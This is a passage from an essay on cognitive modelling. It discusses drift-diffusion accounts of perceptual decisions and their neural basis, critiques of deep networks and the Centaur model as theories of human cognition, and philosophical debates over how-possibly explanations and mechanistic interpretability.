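A global workspace would be a feature of the whole mind, and the theory doesn't specify most of its operations. Researchers have a far more exact model of a smaller phenomenon, choosing between two answers about something one can see. In monkeys and mice, they can also record from and silence the parts of the brain that might carry out this choice.

### Drifting towards an answer

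In a typical experiment, a person or monkey watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some dots move together to the left or right while the rest jump at random, and the viewer has to report the shared direction. When fewer dots move together, viewers take longer and make more mistakes.

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 for recognising items in memory, explains both effects with one process. The viewer keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. Evidence for "right" raises the total and evidence for "left" lowers it. The viewer answers "right" when the total reaches a bound, *a*, and "left" when it reaches −*a*. In each tiny stretch of time, d*t*, the total *x* changes by

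d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

The drift rate *v* is the strength of the evidence, d*W* is random noise, and *s* is the size of the noise. If *s* is 1 and the dots are moving right, these formulas give the chance of a correct answer and the average time to reach a decision:

chance correct = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²ᵃᵛ)

average time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*)

The function tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when the input is large.

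| Drift rate *v* | Bound *a* | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 s |

Stronger evidence makes the viewer faster and more accurate, while a higher bound makes the viewer more accurate but slower. Two viewers can both get 73 per cent right, one because the evidence is weak and the other because the bound is low, but the first takes four times as long. A researcher who measures times as well as errors can therefore tell whether a viewer makes errors because the task is hard or because the viewer is hasty.

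The model also correctly predicts that response times will have a long tail of slow answers. But its simplest version predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, and on hard tasks people's errors are often slower. Modellers can account for this by letting the drift rate vary between trials, so that most errors come from trials with weak evidence, which are slower. This assumption is reasonable, but it also lets the model fit a wider range of possible results.

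Someone could also do fairly well on the task without adding up the evidence, by answering from one random moment of the motion. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (2023) compares such strategies with accumulation, using tasks in which the evidence arrives in separate pulses. Suppose the early pulses strongly favour "right" and the late ones favour neither side. A viewer who adds them up will nearly always answer "right". One who relies on either the early or the late pulses at random will answer "right" only about 75 per cent of the time, because half of the trials come down to a guess. The results favoured accumulation in monkeys, rats and people.

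### Neurons that ramp

Physiologists found a candidate for the running total in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of a monkey's brain. Many neurons there fire before the eyes jump to a particular place, and monkeys in these experiments answer by looking at a target on the left or right. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (2012) describes how a neuron's firing rate ramped up before the monkey chose the target in that neuron's preferred place, and rose more steeply when more dots moved together. Just before the eye movement, the rate reached about the same level however strong the motion had been, as would a total that drifts up to a fixed bound.

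These curves were averages over many trials, so they could hide sudden jumps, as the average of Newell's ten sudden learners did. If a neuron jumped to a higher firing rate at a different moment on each trial, its average rate would still rise gradually.

In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to the spikes from single trials, and reported that the stepping model described most LIP neurons better. If they were right, each neuron might be signaling a decision that had already been made, and the running total of evidence might be kept elsewhere.

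A group of neurons can keep a running total even if each neuron's firing rate jumps in a single step. If a hundred neurons jump at different moments during one trial, the number that have jumped rises gradually. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* makes a similar point, that stepping neurons can add up to a ramping population. To see whether this happens, researchers need to record many neurons during the same decision. That was difficult for years because, according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025), LIP neurons that prefer the same location aren't grouped together, so an electrode seldom picked up more than a few of them.

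Newer probes can record from hundreds of sites at once. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes simultaneous recordings from LIP and the superior colliculus, which helps move the eyes. Activity in the two areas looked similar when averaged over trials, but on single trials LIP activity wandered upwards like a noisy running total, while the colliculus fired in bursts. The researchers proposed that LIP holds the total and that a burst in the colliculus ends the decision once the total is high enough.

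They tested this by silencing part of the colliculus with muscimol. If the colliculus detects when the total has reached the bound, weakening it should make LIP activity climb higher before the monkey answers. If the drug only weakened the evidence, LIP activity should take longer to reach its usual level. LIP's firing rate just before the end of the decision rose from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes a second, as the first account predicts. The drug also slightly slowed the early build-up in LIP, so its effect wasn't confined to the bound.

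The drift-diffusion model separates adding up evidence from stopping when the total reaches a bound, and it predicts different results when either process is impaired. Without the model, a researcher would have known only that silencing the colliculus makes monkeys slower. The model also held up after researchers found that the bound is applied beyond LIP, not where they had first placed it.

### Silencing LIP

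If a monkey keeps its only running total of the evidence in LIP, silencing LIP should severely impair its decisions about the dots. In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with injections of muscimol and found that the monkeys' choices barely changed. Silencing MT, a visual area that responds to motion, made their choices much worse. The monkeys therefore seemed able to decide without LIP, even though it had the activity the theory predicted.

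The drug can change free choices, but perhaps not judgements about evidence. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites studies in which silencing the posterior parietal cortex, which includes LIP, biased animals towards one side when they were free to pick either target.

*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* gives a different explanation. The researchers silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first. Silencing biased the monkeys' decisions, but the bias faded both within a session and over successive sessions, although LIP was still silent. An experimenter who averaged over a whole session, or tested monkeys that had already had LIP silenced several times, might therefore find almost no effect.

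This makes the 2016 result much weaker evidence that LIP has no role. It doesn't restore the original claim that LIP is where monkeys decide, because other areas could evidently take over. Suddenly silencing Nif in finches made it seem more important to the song than it was, whereas quick compensation could make LIP seem uninvolved even if it normally contributes.

Even a lasting deficit wouldn't establish that LIP adds up the evidence, because LIP might receive a finished total from another area and pass it on. Silencing it would then still disrupt the choice. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* notes that neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the superior colliculus also ramp. The paper therefore looks inside LIP for the steps that come before the total, such as converting what the monkey sees into evidence for one answer. An area that only copied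 a total would have no obvious need for those steps. The paper concludes that LIP does the adding itself, though LIP could also receive copies of the earlier steps.

LIP's role in a decision may depend on how the monkey has to answer. Usually one eye movement both ends the decision and reports it. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the two in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. Their monkeys first looked at a neutral target to signal that they had decided, and later looked at one of two other targets to report which way the dots had moved. In this task, LIP represented the end of the decision and its content in distinct but coordinated ways. A model with a single running total tied to a single eye movement may therefore describe the usual task better than it describes LIP.

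### A decision in 279 areas

Most researchers who record brain activity during decisions choose a brain area first, and may then overestimate its importance. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, tried to reduce this bias by recording from almost the whole brain during one task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse turned a wheel to move it to the middle. According to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which uses the data, 12 laboratories recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice.

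*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that signals about the patch appeared briefly in the usual visual areas. Ramping activity followed in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, which also carried information about the choice. Signals related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere.

If activity in almost every area predicts the movement, a researcher who records from just one area is likely to find a signal that makes that area look like a decision area. The recordings therefore count against direct localisation, but they don't show that the whole brain makes the decision. One area could make the decision and send the result to the others, or the signals could reflect the mouse preparing to move its paws and body. The order in which signals appear helps narrow the possibilities, but an early signal can still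 be a by-product.

Some researchers have begun to separate by-products from contributions by silencing an area while recording in it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) describes such an experiment in two visual areas, MT and V4, in four monkeys. The researchers measured how well electrical activity in each area predicted the monkey's choice, before and after silencing the neurons there. A signal that survives the silencing must come from outside those neurons. They concluded that choice signals in one area have several sources, which show up at different frequencies. Repeating this in 279 areas would be a large undertaking.

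### Networks that predict vision

The drift-diffusion model provides a short list of operations for judging dots, but nobody has such a list for recognising a dog. Many vision scientists instead use deep neural networks (networks with many layers) that engineers have trained to label photographs. They show the same photographs to the network and to an animal or person, and measure how well the network's activations predict activity in the brain. This is an unusual form of the synthetic strategy, because researchers can test the model before they know which operations it performs.

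The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks may work quite differently from human vision. In ordinary photographs, many properties of objects are correlated, including shape and texture. Suppose a brain sorts objects by shape and a network sorts them by texture. Both will treat two elephants alike and an elephant and a cat differently, so activity in one will help predict activity in the other. To find out which property each one uses, an experimenter has to vary shape and texture separately. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had done this with pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, but several standard networks used texture.

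Bowers and his colleagues want more experiments like this. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) reports that they called the evidence that networks recognise objects as people do "remarkably weak" and asked for severe tests in Mayo's sense. Testing a network on ordinary photographs isn't a severe test if a network whose operations are quite different from people's would also score highly.

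Geirhos was among those who thought the criticism went too far. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, replied that networks change fast and that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". They also want models that can take an actual image as input and that both predict and explain, and they value the two goals equally. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that networks offer psychology a general framework for studying human cognition as a whole without losing sight of individual phenomena. Bowers's group responded that they had never proposed abandoning networks.

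Networks improve, so we can't rule out that one could work like human vision, but future improvements don't make a current network a good model. If engineers train the next network to recognize objects by shape, its success with the elephant-skinned cat will be weaker evidence that it works like human vision, since they chose the training to produce that success. If the network also made the mistakes humans make, without being trained to, that would be stronger evidence.

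### Centaur

Newell had hoped for a single program that could do many psychological tasks when given the instructions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe a model that looks similar, called Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote the data from 160 experiments as text, including the instructions and every choice each participant made. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices in gambling games, memory tests and other tasks. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left its original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

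They trained it on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment.

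Centaur also did well on tasks that differed from its training. When a story about spaceships was replaced with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61 (lower is better). In a game with three slot machines instead of the usual two, Centaur scored 0.42. The specialised model scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among the three machines. On logic questions, which Binz's team had deliberately left out of the training, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

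The comparison disadvantaged the psychologists' models more than it appears to. Binz and colleagues gave each model a single set of parameter values for all participants, and for new tasks they took the values from the most similar old experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists normally fit such models to each person. Centaur, however, could adjust to each person by using their earlier choices in the transcript.

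### Predicting the next choice

Namazova and colleagues also distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. Imagine somebody who picks the left-hand slot machine fifty times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the right-hand one fifty times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will correctly predict 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the model plays using its own previous choices as input, it will never switch machines.

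When Centaur played by itself in a game like the one above, it switched only weakly after the payouts reversed, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. The choices to be predicted in this game came from a standard learning model, not from people, so this isn't a direct comparison with human behaviour. In the Wisconsin card test, a player must discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made far more errors than people do, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

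Binz and colleagues had run Centaur by itself too, with better results. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines with either one or six free choices left, and they explore more when they have six. Binz's team found that Centaur won about as many points as people, 54.1 against 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova's team found that Centaur didn't respond to the number of choices left. The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the task was designed to reveal the effect of the number of choices left, so a model of how people explore ought to show it.

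Other critics asked what information Centaur uses. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that Centaur beat specialised models even when they removed the task and left the history of choices, but did worse on other tasks without that history. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made more extreme changes to the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Given only the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four. When the instructions were replaced with one to always output the letter J, Centaur did not follow this instruction and beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

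Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions, but their results are better evidence that it relies on patterns in people's choices, such as a habit of repeating or alternating. The instruction to answer J was followed by a record of the participant pressing other keys, so anyone trying to predict that person's choices would have reason to ignore the instruction. Centaur also did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information there. Still, if Centaur can predict choices better than a theory of a task without being told what the task is, outperforming the theory can't show that it does the task as people do.

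*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) goes further and argues that Centaur does only one task, continuing stories about experiments. That is a fair description of its training, but a network trained only to continue text can still develop separate internal operations for different problems, as the Texas features in Claude suggest.

Centaur also lacks some human limits. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a republished *Science* article, reports that Bowers and colleagues got it to recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and to output response times of one millisecond. Bowers's group object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had tested it severely, that it has none of the basic constraints on human thinking, and that even a perfect imitation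 would leave its behaviour unexplained. The memory result matters most here because psychologists have used people's limits to rule out many models, and a system that can hold 256 digits can't explain why human memory is so limited.

Binz's team also looked for evidence beyond behaviour. Centaur's activations predicted brain scans of people playing a decision game better than Llama's did. In a second comparison, with people reading sentences, the improvement was tiny and not significant at any single layer. The objection to the vision networks applies here too, because a model can predict brain activity by tracking something that only correlates with what the brain computes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether reproducing behaviour is evidence that the underlying processes match.

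When critics told The New York Times (2025) that the goal was understanding, not prediction, Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet provide a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) notes that an earlier draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim the team toned down before publication. Binz's team didn't respond when Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

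### Models that researchers can read

The best defence of Centaur is an example of its use. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved them. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices in words. DeepSeek-R1 suggested, among other things, that people count the approvals and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team turned this into a formal model, which did better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better.

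They then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and the new model had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. Suppose the best expert approves product A, and the two least reliable approve B. Counting approvals gives A 1 point and B 2, while the other strategy gives A 1 and B 0.375. With equal weights, the averages are 1 for A and 1.19 for B, so the model now predicts a close choice where it used to predict B. The revised model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read how it works.

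The team revised the model after looking at the choices it then had to fit, so a test on new participants would be more convincing. But the team had learned from Centaur that those choices were predictable and where to look for the model's missing part. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues have since repeated this kind of refinement in several rounds.

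Other researchers make the network small enough to understand. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) trained networks with one to four units to predict the choices of animals and people learning which options led to rewards. A recurrent network carries its activations from one trial to the next, so a one-unit network has to summarise all past trials in a single number. These networks often predicted choices better than classical models, and as well as much larger networks.

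A researcher can plot how the trained unit's number changes after each outcome. In a standard learning model, a reward of 1 moves an option's value a fixed share of the way to 1. If the share is a half, a value of 0.2 goes up by 0.4 and a value of 0.8 by 0.1, and the increases fall on a straight line. If the line for the trained unit bends, the animal is probably learning by some other rule. If adding a third unit doesn't improve the predictions, two remembered numbers are enough for the behaviour. But by Moore's proof, the brain may still contain a larger machine than the smallest one that behaves the same way.

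Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, search for a program instead of using the network. A language model writes short programs that could produce the observed choices, a computer scores how well each one fits the data, and the language model writes new versions of the best. For each of three species doing a reward-learning task, the search found programs that beat the best existing models. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) presents DataDIVER, a related system meant to reduce the human work of getting new ideas from such data.

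A readable program can still be wrong. An automatic search tries far more candidates than a psychologist could, so it is more likely to find one that fits the data well but has the wrong mechanism, and the study with the imaginary doctors showed how easily different kinds of model can produce similar behavior. But a readable program gives researchers specific things to look for. If it keeps one number for how much reward an option has given and another for how often the animal has chosen it, a physiologist can reward the animal for a choice it rarely makes and look for neural activity that changes with one number and not the other.

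## Whether a model of a possible mechanism explains anything

A program that predicts an animal's choices can be easy to read and still describe a mechanism the animal doesn't have. Some philosophers hold that a model of a possible mechanism explains nothing until its parts turn out to be real, while others think that showing how something could happen is useful in itself.

### Two programs that sort a list

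Suppose a computer sorts lists of numbers and nobody can see its code. An investigator proposes that it sorts by insertion, the way many people arrange a hand of cards. It would take each number in turn and slide it back to its place among the numbers before it. But the computer actually sorts by selection. In each round, it finds the smallest number it hasn't placed yet and swaps it into the next position from the front.

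| After round | Insertion (the investigator's model) | Selection (the program that is running) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The two programs return the same answer for every list of numbers, so insertion is a how-possibly model of this computer. The model is false, but it is complete rather than a sketch, because the investigator can write out every step and run it.

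### Whether the parts must be real

Craver would say that the insertion program doesn't explain how this computer sorts, because nothing in the computer slides a number back into place. He uses the example of a barometer to distinguish predicting from explaining. The reading falls before a storm, but forcing the needle down won't bring rain. Someone who can explain a system can answer more questions about what would happen if it were altered, and so has more control over it.

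Craver finds indirect support in Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven chimpanzees learned to push from the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept choosing the far end. Craver takes this to show that they had learned a rule without understanding the tube. This evidence is weak, because the old rule still got them the peanut and they had no reason to drop it.

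Psychologists often explain a capacity by dividing it into operations, without localising those operations in the brain. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), call these functional analyses "sketches of mechanisms". They think such an analysis is a mechanistic explanation with some of the structure left out, and neuroscientists complete it by finding that structure. They argue that nobody can tell whether the analysis describes the real causes or only one possible way of dividing up the task unless something ties its operations to components.

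The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that a model can describe real causes even if its components don't match identifiable parts of the brain. One of his examples is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of how people recognise objects. The model marks which features belong to the same object by making the units for those features fire together. Special links with infinite speed synchronise the units. Hummel and Biederman knew that no such links exist in a brain. But distant brain regions sometimes fire in synchrony, so Weiskopf thinks the links stand for something real that the brain achieves in another way.

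That defence works for questions that depend only on the synchrony, such as what would happen to recognition if the units lost it. It doesn't work for explaining how brain regions synchronise, because the mechanism the model uses for this is physically impossible. A model can therefore explain one feature of a system while misrepresenting another.

Weiskopf's *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* makes the case with Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind for a short time. One component, the phonological loop, stores items by their sound and refreshes them through silent speech. People find "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to recall than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", but similarity of meaning makes no difference. If they have to keep repeating some other word aloud while they read the list, similar-sounding words are no longer harder to recall.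 The model predicts this because written words can enter the store only through silent speech, and people can't silently say the words on the list while repeating another word aloud.

Experimenters can therefore change the loop in specific ways and get specific effects without knowing where in the brain it is. Weiskopf argues that components like this pass the same tests for real parts that Craver applied to ion channels. He adds that a central bank is a real part of an economy even though its location explains nothing about how it sets interest rates. However, Baddeley and his colleagues added components to the model when experiments showed they were needed, so some of its success comes from fitting known results. Another model with different components might do equally well, as the serial and parallel accounts of memory search illustrate.

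Weiskopf accepts that evidence for a cognitive model can come from anywhere, including brain scans and lesions, but he denies that a model without neural details is incomplete. A psychologist can fill in a vague box in the model without leaving psychology, by working out what information it stores, in what form and how much. Finding out how neurons do this is a further task that answers different questions. Neuroscientists also stop at some level of detail, since they explain a nerve impulse by its ion channels without describing every particle in them.

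Mechanists can answer the point about location by defining parts permissively. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich counts as a part any set of structural properties that researchers can reliably detect, even if it lacks neat boundaries or a single location. The phonological loop could then be part of a mechanism even if it were spread over half the brain. Weiskopf objects that if parts can be this diffuse, calling something a mechanism tells us very little. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "mechanism", since, as Povich notes, both sides want explanations that let us work out what would happen if things were different and control the outcome.

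### Sketches that nobody fills in

In *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, Stinson (2013) tests the claim about sketches against the history of two filters. The sodium channel in a nerve cell lets sodium ions through and keeps larger potassium ions out. A 1977 diagram showed its gate as a shapeless blob with a dotted outline. By 1991 the drawing had a hinged gate connected to a voltage sensor. Researchers later found that one of the channel's two gates is a section of the protein that works like a ball on a tether. They filled in this sketch the way Piccinini and Craver describe.

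The other filter is the one Donald Broadbent proposed in 1958 to explain why people can follow one voice in a crowded room and miss the rest. He deliberately said nothing about what the filter was made of, though he hoped physiologists would recognise it if they found it. Stinson follows the model through several decades of revision, in which psychologists changed where information goes and what gets through but didn't replace the filter with parts of the brain. She also points out that Piccinini and Craver give no example of a cognitive model that anyone completed in the way they describe.

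The history is good evidence about what psychologists were trying to do, but weaker evidence about whether their models lacked anything, because in 1958 there were few ways to look for such a filter in a living brain.

In her second argument, which doesn't depend on history, Stinson compares cognitive models with two kinds of diagram that programmers draw. One shows the order of a program's operations, and the other shows where its data travel. Neither is a rough drawing of the hardware. To turn one into a hardware diagram, an engineer would have to add information about the machine and would lose some of what the original contained. The same processor can run any number of programs, and if the order of operations explains a result, knowing which register held an instruction doesn't help.

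She is right about the sorting computer. If someone asks why 1 was already at the front after the first round, "It finds the smallest number and swaps it to the front" is a full answer, and a map of the chip's transistors wouldn't improve it. But that description wouldn't explain why the computer makes mistakes when it overheats. An engineer would need to know about the transistors to explain that.

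The sorting case also makes the dispute look narrower than its participants suggest. Weiskopf and Stinson think a good cognitive model gets the order of operations right. The insertion program gets it wrong, so they have no more reason than Craver to accept it as the explanation. They disagree with Piccinini and Craver about whether the correct program, "select and swap", is a finished explanation or a sketch of one. Defending abstract models is therefore different from defending false ones, and anyone who sees some value in the insertion program needs a different argument for it.

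### Showing that something could happen

The phrase "how possibly" comes from the philosopher William Dray. In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), he argued against the view that explaining an event always means showing that it had to happen. He imagined people listening to a baseball game on the radio. The commentator says that a ball is about to hit high up on the fence, and then that a fielder has caught it. The listeners know that the ball was some twenty feet up, so they can't see how anybody could have reached it. They would stop being puzzled if they learned that the fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. This explanation removes their reason for thinking that he couldn't have caught the ball, but it doesn't show that he was bound to catch it.

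Dray's explanation isn't a how-possibly model in Craver's sense, because the fielder really climbed the ladder. A listener who guessed that the fielder had scrambled up the fence would have a how-possibly model. Like Dray's explanation, the guess would make the catch seem less impossible, but it would be wrong about how he did it.

Philippe Verreault-Julien separates the two claims in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (2019). A how-actually explanation has the form "*p* because *q*", while a how-possibly explanation has the form "it is possible that *p* because *q*". The second is weaker, but it can still be false and needs its own evidence. Suppose another listener guesses that the fielder stood on a teammate's shoulders. That would let him reach only about thirteen feet, so it isn't even a possible explanation of the catch. Neuberg's pathway for fermentation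 had a similar weakness, because showing that its atoms balanced did not show that it was possible in yeast.

A well-supported possibility can correct a mistaken belief about what a phenomenon requires. Till Grüne-Yanoff argued this in *Learning from minimal economic models* (2009), using the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The board often ended up divided into large blocks, even when the rule allowed every coin to stay in place as a local minority. Many people had assumed that such sharp segregation requires strong prejudice. The model gave them a reason to doubt that, but it couldn't show what had divided any real city.

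The insertion program could be used in the same way. If somebody claimed that a computer can't sort a list without making a second copy of it, the investigator could refute the claim by running insertion, which rearranges the numbers where they are. The refutation would hold even though the computer in question runs a different program. But a program is useful in this way only if somebody has held the mistaken belief. Nobody today doubts that lists can be sorted in place, so another program that does so would refute nothing.

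Possible mechanisms also give researchers a list of alternatives to test. Stinson reproduces a chart by Bertil Hille of twelve ways an ion channel's gate might work, such as swinging, sliding, twisting, pinching shut or being plugged by a ball. Several different designs turned out to exist, so a model that is false of one system may be true of another. One of the sodium channel's gates is plugged by a ball, one kind of potassium channel bends at a hinge, and a channel that responds to the chemical acetylcholine opens by rotating part of its protein.

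According to Weiskopf, merely possible mechanisms are enough to explain why physically very different systems all have the same capacity. The explanation describes the several ways a system can have that capacity. If someone asks why so many unrelated machines can sort, the answer should include insertion sort even though this computer doesn't use it.

A possible mechanism can also mislead researchers who have no serious alternative to it, as Neuberg's pathway did. A how-possibly model seems most useful when it comes with rivals and some idea of how to tell them apart. The sorting investigator would do better to write down both programs and interrupt the computer after one round. The list should then read 3, 4, 2, 1 if he is right and 1, 4, 2, 3 if the computer uses selection.

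### Stripes in the desert

Alisa Bokulich argued in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (2014) that the same model can be a how-possibly explanation of one thing and a how-actually explanation of another. Tiger bush is dryland vegetation that grows in long bands separated by bare ground, and it looks like a tiger's coat from the air. Scientists have reproduced the stripes with several quite different computer models. In many of them, plants help close neighbours, for example by letting more rain soak into the soil, but compete for water with plants farther away. The models differ in how the water and the plants spread.

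If a scientist asks why plants on dry land can grow in stripes even on uniform soil, the answer may be that short-range help and long-range competition between plants are enough to produce the pattern. There can be good evidence for this while the details remain uncertain. If she asks which processes formed the stripes on a particular hillside in Niger, each detailed model may still describe only a possible mechanism. Bokulich concludes that whether an explanation counts as how-possibly or how-actually depends on how abstractly one frames the phenomenon, so adding detail doesn't automatically move a model closer to how-actually.

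By her argument, the insertion program deserves a little more credit. In both insertion and selection, an ordered stretch at the front of the list grows by one number in every round. Somebody who studied only the insertion program could arrive at this description, and it would be true of the computer. It also has some content, because other sorting programs, such as those that sort the two halves of a list separately and then merge them, don't work like that. But until the investigator checks his computer, he has no good reason for his belief that it works this way, even though the belief is true.

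### What the model is for

If the investigator only wants to know what the computer will return for a given list of numbers, the wrong program will always be as good as the right one. It won't be as good for predicting how long the computer will take. Insertion needs only 999 comparisons for a thousand numbers that are already in order, because each number stays where it is. Selection needs 499,500 for any list of that length, because it always has to search for the smallest number left. If the investigator thinks the computer uses insertion when it actually uses selection, he would wrongly promise his customers that lists already in order will be quick to sort.

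The programs can also give different answers when the computer gets a new kind of input. Suppose a shop starts using it to sort customers by age, from a list in alphabetical order: Ann, 30; Bob, 30; Cal, 20. Insertion would move Cal to the front, which gives Cal, Ann, Bob. The running program swaps Cal with Ann, which gives Cal, Bob, Ann. Both results are in order of age, but the second no longer lists Ann and Bob alphabetically. Years of tests on plain numbers couldn't have revealed this difference, because swapping two equal numbers leaves the list unchanged. As Craver points out, two possible mechanisms can behave the same way under normal conditions and behave differently under unusual ones.

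The shop now wants the fault repaired. An engineer who thinks the program sorts by insertion will suspect the comparison, because an insertion program mixes up people of the same age only if it treats equal ages as out of order. She will find nothing wrong with the comparison, because the fault comes from the swap, which moved Ann past Bob to make room for Cal. But she could also repair the fault without knowing the mechanism, by telling the computer to sort by age and then by name, which would work whichever program it uses. People often try repairs of this kind first.

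So the value of the false model depends on what it is used for. It predicts ordinary answers perfectly and is sometimes harmless when used for repairs, but it doesn't predict failures that depend on the steps. Judging the model only by past success would miss this problem, because its predictions are all correct until the first customer list.

### The link between a model and its target

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan (not the Sullivan who wrote about optogenetics) argues that "link uncertainty" limits what people can learn about the world from a trained neural network that nobody can read. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to be about. She considers this a greater obstacle to understanding than the network's complexity.

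Sullivan contrasts two networks that classify photographs. One identifies skin cancer. Doctors already have a great deal of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding. The other was meant to identify people's sexual orientation from their faces, and its designers suggested that hormones before birth explained the result. There was little evidence for that link, and the network might have been using grooming or the style of the photographs. Sullivan thinks the second network offers much less understanding, although the two are about equally hard to interpret.

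The insertion program supports half of her view. The program is completely transparent, but someone who understands it still knows nothing about how the computer works without evidence connecting the two. Her claim that an unreadable model can provide understanding is less convincing. In the skin cancer case, most of the understanding seems to come from the earlier medical research. The network's success may confirm that photographs contain enough information for a diagnosis, but a doctor who wants to know which features of a mole matter, and why, will have to examine how the network works or study patients again.

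Researchers who do open a network need a similar link, between their explanation and the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations. The sorting table shows the difference, since insertion matches the running program in the last row but not after the first or second round.

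They also set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside:

- It must be about the network itself, and not about a larger product that adds search tools or several networks working together.
- It must refer to things that really exist in the network, which rules out convenient fictions.
- It must trace the causes step by step from input to output without gaps.
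- It must be possible for evidence to prove it wrong.

Because of the second condition, Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Craver about Hummel and Biederman's infinitely fast links, but they agree with Weiskopf and Stinson about the level at which to explain. A complete list of the activations would match the network perfectly at every layer but explain very little. They therefore also want explanations to be compressed into a form that people can follow, in the way that an equation for a pendulum is shorter than a record of all its positions.

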